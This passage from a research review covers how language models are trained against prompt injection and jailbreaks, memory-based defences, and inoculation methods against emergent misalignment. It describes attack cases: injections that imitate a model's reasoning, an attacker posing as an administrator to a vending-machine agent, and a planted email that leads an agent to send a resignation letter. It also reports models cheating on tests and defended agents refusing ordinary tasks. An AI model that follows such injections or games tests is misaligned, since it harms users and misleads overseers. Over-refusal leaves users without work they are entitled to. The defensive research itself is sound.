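3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did, and revises. It can repeat this many times before it submits a final version.
4. Other programs and judge models check that the attack is legitimate. If GPT-Red has changed something that a real attacker could not reach, it earns nothing.
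5. The training program inserts the final attack and lets the defender carry on with the task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both.

In step 3, GPT-Red has more information than most outsiders would. It sometimes receives everything the defender wrote while working on the task, along with the probability the defender assigned to each token.

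Step 1 uses several defenders to keep the attacks varied. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same problem that PIPETTE addressed by rewarding new techniques. Wallace and colleagues instead added defenders that were strong against different attacks, so that no single trick worked on all of them. As a check, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

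They also ran smaller experiments to see whether the attacker's own training mattered. A defender became more robust, and improved faster, when it trained against a learning attacker than when it trained against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could test its drafts. The learning attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another. The two were not just cycling through the same strategies, because later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking every version of the defender, including old ones.

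OpenAI used about as much computing for the full run as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, though they don't say how much computing it used.

One kind of attack that emerged late in training imitates the target model's private reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the agenda of a youth flag-football camp, and the assistant searches the web. One search result contains lines that read like the assistant's thoughts, including a reminder that the agenda must tell people to wire registration fees to a certain bank account. GPT-5.1 treated these lines as its own conclusions and put the account number in the agenda, while GPT-5.6 recognised them as an injection and ignored them.

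To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of them and the human red-teamers in 13 per cent.

Some of this advantage probably comes from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test. But GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both could test their drafts, so its training mattered too. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

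GPT-Red also succeeded against a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real one. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 had already seen

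OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It had already been training its models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, since GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The imitation-reasoning attacks had succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of its generation. GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect injections, which are hidden in material that the model reads for somebody else, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates as 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for its sister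 model Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, another sister model.

OpenAI found no loss of general ability and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than more refusals. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to GPT-Red, but the smaller experiments make it likely that self-play contributed substantially.

How far these results carry over depends on who wrote the attacks in each test and whether the attacker could adjust them to GPT-5.6.

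| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker test drafts on GPT-5.6? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | GPT-Red | No | 11% to just under 50% |
| Imitation of the model's reasoning | A related attacker that specialised in it | No | Under 10% |
| Contest scenarios, with new attacks | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% |
| Hard direct injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% |
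| Contest scenarios, with the original attacks | People | No | 0% |

The first row combines several tests. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on tasks they had kept out of training, including one set from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model works on software with access to files and other tools. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in every test and 89 per cent in the best, so its robustness did carry over to stronger attacks and new tasks. The failure counts are slightly too high because some test cases were ambiguous or wrongly graded.

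But four of the five rows test the model against GPT-Red or a close relative. Only the attacks in the last row came from complete outsiders, who wrote them in 2025 for older models. GPT-5.6's perfect score there shows that it resists some attacks it didn't train on, but not how well it would resist new attacks that the same people designed for it. The paper also reports that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from players of an online game, but those attacks are even older.

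### From the Atlas browser to GPT-6

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI had used a similar loop on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again.

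In one case, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025 it sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users, along with changes to the surrounding safeguards. The company can also add techniques it sees criminals using. Unlike revaccination, this training requires new attacks each time.

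The loop gives OpenAI a head start because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning and outsiders can't. The company says the attacker found strategies absent from its human red teaming and from outside reports. But it gives no success rates before and after the update, so readers can't tell from this account how much the retraining helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

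OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on the company's next-generation model, which continued the GPT-Red approach. Astra withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood 96.23 per cent of indirect injections, so the failure rate for these fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18.

The improvement against outsiders' attacks was much smaller. Gray Swan, a company that runs public prompt-injection contests, tested both models on 1,810 attacks from contests held in 2026. It estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario would have a 27.0 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5 per cent chance against Astra, a factor of about three.

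These numbers measure different things, because OpenAI's figures are per attempt. We can convert them roughly by assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is then

$$1-(1-0.0377)^{15}\approx 44\%\quad\text{for Sol},\qquad 1-(1-0.0021)^{15}\approx 3\%\quad\text{for Astra}.$$

That is still a roughly 14-fold fall. The assumption is crude, since some scenarios are surely easier to attack than others, and the two sets of tasks differ. But the gap is consistent with part of Astra's improvement being specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

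The jailbreak tests for Astra relied less on attackers used in training. Half the prompts in each of the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra refused between 91.5 and 98.3 per cent of all the prompts, depending on the subject. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 to 59 per cent, but OpenAI had chosen prompts that worked against earlier models, so the comparison overstates Astra's advantage. In another test, attackers adjusted their approach over a long conversation. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training either, and describes them as quite different from the ones it had used. Astra again did better than earlier models.

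Four outside companies also tried to jailbreak Astra using human and automated methods, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They attacked the model together with its filters and other safeguards, so the result is evidence about the whole system and much weaker evidence about what training did to the model.

### A fresh attacker

In Go, the decisive test came after the defence was finished, when the researchers froze the final program and trained an attacker against it. OpenAI has published no such test of GPT-5.6 or Astra. GPT-Red could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights were not updated after it trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The closest equivalent in Go is a match between the final KataGo and attackers from earlier rounds. Those attackers could also adapt during a game, because they ran the final program's network to predict its moves,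 but KataGo still beat them easily. The 42 per cent result came only after further training against the final program.

GPT-5.5 faced a test much closer to the decisive one, and it failed. OpenAI had trained it and its recent predecessors on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red. GPT-Red then trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5, and by the end it could find working attacks on all of them. It was a stronger attacker as well as a new one, because it used more computing than the earlier attackers had. The earlier exposure still helped, since GPT-Red succeeded less often with each successive model. But the overall pattern is the same as in Go, where the model withstands the attackers it has trained against and the next attacker finds a different attack that works.

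Some smaller language models have faced attackers trained from scratch against their final version, with mixed results. In Shah and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B withstood every jailbreak but often failed against prompt injections. The attackers were also small models. Milad Nasr, first author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, helped develop GPT-Red, so OpenAI knows that a defence should be tested against attackers designed to beat it.

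The language-model results therefore don't overturn the Go result. Repeated exposure has made each generation of OpenAI's models harder to attack, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they would stay harder to attack if the exposure stopped and attackers kept learning.

There are still reasons to think language models will do better than KataGo, which trained on many rings but could not handle a slightly different one. GPT-5.6 trained on weak attacks and withstood most of the strong ones, and Astra withstood jailbreaks from attackers it had not faced before. A language model may be able to learn a general rule, such as not following instructions on a web page, whereas KataGo learned only a set of cases. OpenAI has also spent heavily on finding varied attacks, which Tseng and colleagues thought a robust Go program would need.

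An outside attacker also has fewer advantages than the attackers in these experiments. Most criminals can't see a model's private reasoning, and a company can suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts. Suspension protects less against indirect injection, because attackers can practise on their own accounts before planting the text on a web page. Still, a model that a newly trained attacker can break in the laboratory might be safe enough in use if training that attacker costs more than the attack would earn.

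A useful test would therefore report how the attacker's success grew as it used more computing, as Tseng and colleagues did. Their separate attacker needed about 500 days on one graphics processor to win more than 60 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 256 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won 4 per cent of games after 1,401 days and had stopped improving. Few people could afford a fresh attacker that needed as much computing as GPT-Red to break Astra, but many could afford one that needed a hundredth as much.

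## Do methods named after vaccines and immune memory work like them?

When OpenAI finds a new attack on one of its models, it must retrain the model before the model itself can resist the attack. Some researchers would prefer a defence that learns while the model is in use, by recording attacks and checking new requests against the record. They describe such systems in terms of antigens, antibodies and immune memory. Others use "vaccine" or "inoculation" for ways of keeping a model from picking up bad traits from its training data. The memory systems work somewhat like immune memory, but most methods for blocking bad traits work quite differently from a vaccine.

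### Matching requests against past attacks

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, describe the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard, which screens requests to a language model. It runs each request through an open model and takes the model's activations at the last token as a signature. Its memory bank holds the signatures of earlier attacks and of harmless requests. The guard looks up the stored signatures most like the new one, $h$, and averages the attacks among them into $h_a$ and the harmless requests into $h_b$. It labels the request a jailbreak if

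$$\frac{h\cdot h_a}{\|h\|\,\|h_a\|}\;>\;\frac{h\cdot h_b}{\|h\|\,\|h_b\|}.$$

Each side is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two agents based on GPT-4o-mini then check the label. One drafts an answer to the request, and the other assesses whether the answer is appropriate and whether the label was right. The guard can then store the result for later use.

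Leng and colleagues also tested the memory and the agents separately, using signatures from Llama-2-7B. The table gives the share of attacks each version caught.

| Attack | Memory and agents | Agents only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (a random-looking ending) | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| Automatically written, readable jailbreak | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| A second model that rewrites the request | 76% | 57% | 72% |
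| Request split into harmless-looking parts | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Request encoded in Base64 | 60% | 88% | 0% |
| Request translated into Zulu | 19% | 16% | 3% |

Of the six attacks, the memory helped a lot against one and made detection worse for two. On average, the guard caught 70 per cent of attacks with the memory and 71 per cent without it. The memory recognised none of the Base64 attacks, and its wrong labels apparently led the agents to let through many that they would have caught by themselves. In another test, the guard's accuracy rose over ten rounds of attacks when it could update its memory, but stayed flat otherwise. This shows that the memory can learn, but if the later prompts resembled the earlier ones, it may have learned little more than how to recognise those.

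*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of adversarial training that runs while the model is in use. After each answer, a detector uses activations from a middle layer to classify the answer as harmful or not. If it is harmful, the system stores the request with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on its stored attacks, mixed with ordinary questions to limit over-refusal. This training changes only layers after the one the detector uses, so it can't disturb the detector.

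The first few attacks of a new kind succeed because the system learns only from harmful answers. In one test, the attacker hid harmful requests in pictures of text. These attacks had always worked on the original model, but only 1.4 per cent succeeded with the new system, all in the first half of the test. The model still answered every ordinary question. An attack counted as a failure if the answer opened with a stock phrase of refusal, whatever came after it.

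Protection against a different attack depended on which attack the model was trained on first. After training on plain pictures of text, it still failed against 84.3 per cent of attacks that used more elaborate pictures, but after training on the elaborate pictures, it resisted all the plain ones. Yu and colleagues also ran 500 plain attacks, then 500 elaborate ones, then 500 plain ones again. The success rates were 1.4, 6.6 and 0 per cent, so the model kept its protection against the first attack, though running only one other attack in between is a weak test of whether that protection lasts.

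### AgentAntibody, step by step

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, built a memory that protects AI agents from prompt injection, including cases where the user never said what was off limits. Suppose a woman asks her agent to deal with requests for an internal report, and one arrives from outside the company. Sending the report fits her instruction, but she would have wanted the agent to ask her first. The agent sends it, and she marks this as a mistake. AgentAntibody is meant to prevent the next such mistake, even if the next request has different wording and comes from somebody else. It works in five steps:

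1. A language model picks out every passage in the incoming material that could influence the agent, harmless or not. It describes the action each passage calls for, the means of persuasion, and the connection with the user's task. Names, addresses and amounts go into a separate list.
2. The system compares this description with its stored records, which Weng and colleagues call antibodies.
3. If a record matches, the agent applies the response stored with it. It may delete the passage, rule out a particular recipient, change its plan or ask the user.
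4. Afterwards the user can mark an action as a missed attack or a false alarm. The system makes a new record from a missed attack that matched nothing. Otherwise it edits the record that affected the action.
5. A validator checks the change before the system saves it. It strips out names and addresses, makes sure the record still recognises a reworded attack, and replays the event to see whether the new record would have handled it correctly.

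In step 2, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the record covers each of the three parts of the description. Call these scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Each record also lists conditions that should hold and exceptions that rule out a match. The confidence in a match is

$$C=\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}\cdot G,$$

where $G$ is the share of the conditions that hold, or 0 if any exception applies. If a second outsider asks for the report and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with every condition met, $C$ is 0.8. If the sender turns out to be a colleague, and the record lists colleagues as an exception, $C$ is 0. The record matches if $C$ reaches its threshold, which the system can raise after a false alarm.

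Weng and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, starting each stream of 80 attacks with an empty library. On average, 35 per cent of the first five attacks succeeded, but only 6.1 per cent of all 80 did, which means about 4 per cent of the last 75 succeeded. By the end, the average library held only 2.4 records, so a few descriptions covered most of the attacks.

Much of this protection depended on storing a description of each attack instead of its exact words. On a benchmark of unstated limits, like the one on sharing the report, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the full system, but all of them succeeded when the library stored exact wording. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, storing exact wording raised the success rate only from 3.8 to 10.4 per cent, and the rate for an agent with no defence was 46.6 per cent.

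This is a kind of cross-protection, and the records also improve with use. When the researchers stopped the system from editing existing records, more attacks succeeded on every benchmark. But AgentAntibody has nothing like the competition among B cells, because a language model writes only one change and the validator accepts or rejects it. The system also needs a user who notices mistakes, and the attacks in these tests were not adaptive.

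Weng and colleagues also tried starting with what they call a vaccine. Three experienced users of AI agents each wrote three records for every scenario, and the average success rate over 80 attacks fell to 2.0 per cent. The users wrote these records without seeing any attacks, so the records were closer to a list of precautions than to a vaccine.

Fine-tuning can't overwrite records kept outside the model, but whether a replacement model could use them depends on their form. AgentAntibody stores its records as text, which another model can use. The Adaptive Guard's signatures are activations from one particular model, so a model with different weights would need new ones.

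### When the memory is wrong, full or poisoned

A memory that stores harmless requests as attacks can make a model less useful. When Yu and colleagues tried a simpler detector, it mistakenly flagged more ordinary requests, and the system then trained the model to refuse them. In a test, Llama-3 refused 19.7 per cent of ordinary requests with the simpler detector and 0.2 per cent with the full one. In AgentAntibody, a user who reports a false alarm can add an exception to the record, which is easier than correcting a mistake that has been trained into a model's weights.

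In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) studied a defence that keeps a memory of written rules, each describing a type of disguise, such as role-play within role-play. The system stores at most four rules for each type and applies at most two to a request. On one small model, it cut the success rate of a jailbreak disguised as code from 57 to 1.4 per cent. But as the memory filled with rules for four families of attack, the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 3.6 to 9.6 per cent.

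Hu and Hooi attribute the problem to the system's request classifier, which mistook harmless phrases like "kill a process" (stopping a program) for attacks, and not to the growing memory. But a misclassified request is refused only if a rule applies to it, so the same classifier causes more wrongful refusals as the memory gains rules. The system can't yet remove outdated rules or resolve conflicts between rules, and Hu and Hooi leave open how well it would work over a very long stream of requests.

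An attacker might also poison a memory by getting it to store something false. If a jailbreak got past the Adaptive Guard's agents and was stored as a harmless request, later jailbreaks like it would look harmless too. To limit this, the guard holds new entries in a short-term memory and promotes only some of them. AgentAntibody's validator also gives some protection, but it checks whether a record fits the user's verdict, not whether the verdict was right. Weng and colleagues name poisoning as a threat, but in their main experiments the attackers target the agent, not the library.

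### Small doses of falsehood

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, tried to make models better at rejecting misinformation. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, and paired each with a correction based on fact-checkers' work. They then fine-tuned four small models on these pairs mixed with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5 per cent of the examples. The models learned to reject or correct the claims.

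The models' average rejection rate for 200 false claims that were not in the training data rose from 45.8 to 76.0 per cent. Their average score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent. Protection was weaker on subjects outside the training data. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 per cent of new false claims about health, 68.5 per cent of those about science and 61.8 per cent of those about politics.

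Larger doses increased the rejection rate, with diminishing returns. For one model it was 64.5 per cent at a dose of 2 per cent, 79.0 at 5 per cent and 85.0 at 20 per cent. At the largest dose, the model's score on a general exam fell from 58.4 to 55.2 per cent. Raza and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain may have come from fine-tuning in general. The effect of dose suggests that the false claims also contributed.

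This is fairly close to vaccination, because training exposed the models to a harmless form of the threat and taught them a response they could use later. It is also ordinary supervised training, like that used against jailbreaks, with false claims in place of attacks. Raza and colleagues expect models to need boosters as new falsehoods appear, but leave it to later work to determine how often.

### Supplying a bad trait during training

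A developer may have useful training data that also teaches something unwanted. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to block such side effects. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for evil, the researchers have the model give evil and non-evil answers, average the activations for each, and subtract:

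$$v=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{not evil}}.$$

Preventative steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations during training, changing $h$ to $h+\varepsilon v$. This makes the model act more evil while it trains on the bad data. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends. Anthropic calls this "loosely analogous" to a vaccine, and explains that the model no longer has to change its personality to fit the data because adding the vector already supplies that change.

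*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests the method on the common problem that teaching a model new facts can also make it hallucinate, or make things up, more often. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 recent facts. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but it also hallucinated more. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, and the model still got 79 per cent of the facts right. Subtracting the vector after training also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy on the facts fell to 37 per cent.

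Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Telling a model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code.

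In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming solutions that cheated by working only for the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same data without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training.

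The explanation is much like Anthropic's. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts little pressure on the model to make cheating part of its normal behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training with how well it protected the model afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, the instructions brought out no cheating, but some still protected the model. Wording could also matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model from learning to flatter users much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

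An inoculation instruction seems to work only if the model connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues found further support for this by teaching a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Alice" inoculated the model against writing in capitals only after this training.

Inoculation requires the developer to know in advance which trait to block. Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful prompts, and that longer training could weaken its effect.

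### Relieving the pressure, or reversing it

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found that preventative steering and inoculation prompting affect training differently, although they sound like two versions of one method. They compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers and scoring the trained models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil. They also measured how strongly the training signal pushed the model's activations along the evil vector at the start of training, where a negative number means a push away from evil.

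| Measurement | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Push along the evil vector | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the evil data before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Effect on the score of an already evil model | n/a | −61.0 | −0.7 |

Inoculation lowered the loss and brought the push close to zero, as one would expect if the prompt had already accounted for the evil answers. Steering raised the loss and reversed the push. It also removed much of the evil from a model that had already learned it, while inoculation barely changed such a model. (This was with three prompts used in rotation. Single prompts did somewhat better, but still much worse than steering.)

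A toy example shows how steering a model toward evil during training can leave it less evil afterward. Suppose the data fit best when total evil is 3, and the loss is $(3-a-\varepsilon)^2$, where $a$ is the model's own evil and $\varepsilon$ is the amount steering adds. The model starts with $a=0$. Without steering, the loss is 9 and training pushes $a$ up. With $\varepsilon=2$, the loss is 1 and the push is weaker. With $\varepsilon=7$, the loss is 16 and training pushes $a$ below 0, so when the developer removes the steering, the model is less evil than when it started.

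Both methods therefore reduce the pressure to learn a trait, and strong steering also pushes against the trait. Neither works much like a vaccine, which provokes a response that the body then remembers. The protection comes from a vector or an instruction that the developer removes after training, and the developer wants the model to respond to the bad data as little as possible. If someone later trained the model on evil data without the defence, there is no obvious reason it would resist, although it would start with less of the trait if steering had pushed the trait below its original level. Grant and colleagues' main experiments don't test this.

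The explanation is also incomplete. Forcing the training signal to push against the evil vector cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5, so the direction of the push matters. But when the researchers removed the push along that vector altogether, with no other defence, the model still scored 89.6, so relieving the pressure in this one direction was not enough. Removing the push during inoculation didn't change how well inoculation worked, so inoculation must protect the model in some other way. Steering is not fully explained either, because the model trained with it still gave some evil answers even though its activations lay further from evil than the original model's.

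The protection may come partly from the model learning to show the trait only in certain contexts. When Grant and colleagues tested the defended models with a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared. But an unusual prompt is not enough by itself, since random or neutral instructions gave almost no protection.

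The trait can also come back. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still make it broadly malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the evil-assistant instruction, it misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. A developer who tests such a model only with its usual instructions could wrongly conclude that it never learned the trait.

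## What does exposure to attacks cost, and can it do harm?

In Jurin's time, variolation killed about one patient in fifty. The closest counterpart to these deaths in adversarial training is a model that withstands attacks but can no longer perform its task. Training on attacks also uses computing power, and criminals can use the attacks against people who had no part in the training.

### Accuracy given up for robustness

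Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs, an effect researchers first measured in image classifiers. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on ordinary colour photographs, it classified 95.2 per cent of new ones correctly. The same network trained against attacks classified 87.3 per cent of these unaltered photographs correctly, so it made more than twice as many mistakes. Accuracy on handwritten digits hardly fell.

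Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. One clear clue is also +1 or −1 and matches $y$ 90 per cent of the time. There are also 900 faint, independent clues, each averaging $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 1. One faint clue is nearly useless, but the sum of all 900 averages $90y$ with a standard deviation of 30, so its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

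An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.2 moves the average of the sum from $90y$ to $-90y$, so a classifier that relies on the sum is almost always wrong. The same shift can't reverse the clear clue. The most robust classifier therefore ignores the faint clues and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. It loses the other ten points of accuracy because it ignores information that is useful when nobody tampers with it.

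Language models may face some losses of this kind, but many of the losses researchers have measured in them occurred simply because the models learned the wrong lesson from their training examples.

### Agents that stop working

SecAlign trains models to resist prompt injection. It plants an unrelated instruction in a document and trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over following the planted instruction. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that handle things like email and banking. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent.

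SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the document, and the model apparently learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after the developer's instructions. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning. They also used the original model's answers as the preferred ones, so that training would not push it to copy another model's style. The table shows AgentDojo results for this recipe, called Meta-SecAlign, and for a later method, RAISED. The Gemma and Nemotron figures come from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which calls the Meta-SecAlign recipe SecAlign++.

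| Model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Meta-SecAlign | 77.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% |
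| Nemotron-3-Nano | None | 48.5% | 11.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Meta-SecAlign | 50.2% | 4.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% |

Llama's jump to 84.5 per cent is peculiar to that model. Before the training, it often failed to use its tools or kept restarting them. The training happened to stop this, but Chen and colleagues could not establish why.

Gemma's performance fell more on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions in the material they read. Meta-SecAlign cut the share of tasks Gemma completed from 61.7 to 45.6 per cent. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user tells the agent to change a password and not to ask for further help. The original model uses its tools to fetch the verification code and changes the password, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Its training had penalised following instructions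 in such material and had seldom rewarded following legitimate ones.

RAISED addresses this by having a frozen copy of the original model write practice tasks that require such guidance, solve them, and write injections to insert. If $q_i$ is the frozen copy's list of probabilities for token $i$ when there is no injection, training reduces

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),$$

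where $h_i'$ is the text so far, with or without an injection, and $p_\theta$ is the trained model's list. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two lists match. The model therefore learns to carry on as it would have done if the injection were not there. On AgentDyn it completed 60.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, almost as many as before. Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so they have shown that the method is cheap but not how well it stands up to an attacker who adapts.

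Whether a loss of ability is worth accepting depends partly on how often attacks come. On AgentDojo, undefended Gemma completed 64.0 per cent of tasks that contained an attack, and Meta-SecAlign raised this to 74.8 per cent. The defence thus gained 10.8 points on attacked tasks and lost 7.2 on ordinary ones. If a share $f$ of tasks contains an attack, the defended agent completes more work overall only when

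$$10.8f>7.2(1-f),$$

which means that attackers must reach more than 40 per cent of its tasks. For RAISED, the threshold is about 6 per cent. This counts only finished work, though. An unfinished task is a nuisance, while a successful injection might send someone's passwords to a criminal, so a developer could sensibly accept the defence when attacks are much rarer.

### How bad can the damage get?

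Li and Zhao (2026) report the worst losses in *The Autonomy Tax*. They gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small models trained with SecAlign or an older method, StruQ. Mistral-7B's completion rate fell from 50.5 per cent to 14.4 with StruQ and 1.0 with SecAlign. Llama-3-8B's fell from 86.6 per cent to 80.4 with StruQ and 63.9 with SecAlign.

The agent often failed at the first step, before it had read anything an attacker could have altered. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the Llama model trained with SecAlign answered that it could not use files, although it had a tool for doing so. The surrounding software treated this answer as an error and prompted the model again, and the model kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

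These completion rates probably overstate how well all the models did. In every case the completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that any task the agent declared finished counted as complete, even if it was done wrongly. That would explain how an 8-billion-weight model beat the 59.8 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured for the much larger Llama. Li and Zhao's figures are good evidence that defended agents get stuck, but weaker evidence of how much work they do correctly.

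In the same tests, a Llama model trained with Meta-SecAlign completed 85.6 per cent of tasks. But *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the same model completed only 28.6 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, compared with 52.4 per cent for its undefended version. That is a difference of five tasks, 6 against 11 out of 21. The two versions did equally well on banking tasks.

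A developer can also miss damage by testing too narrowly. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that SecAlign and another defence, ASIDE, did not lower models' scores when questions were asked alone, but lowered several scores when worked examples came first. With five examples, ASIDE lowered one model's score on a general exam from 82.3 to 74.1 per cent. *TamperBench* (2026) tested T-Vaccine, a defence meant to keep a model safe through later harmful fine-tuning, and found that T-Vaccine lowered Llama models' scores on a harder exam from about 40 to 8 per cent, no better than guessing. T-Vaccine's developers would have missed this drop because they measured ability only after fine-tuning on particular tasks.

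### Refusing harmless requests

Li and Zhao also gave the models 61 harmless pieces of technical writing containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The undefended Llama-3 and Mistral models refused none of them. After SecAlign training, Llama-3 refused 25 per cent and Mistral refused 36 per cent. After StruQ training, they refused 71 and 55 per cent respectively.

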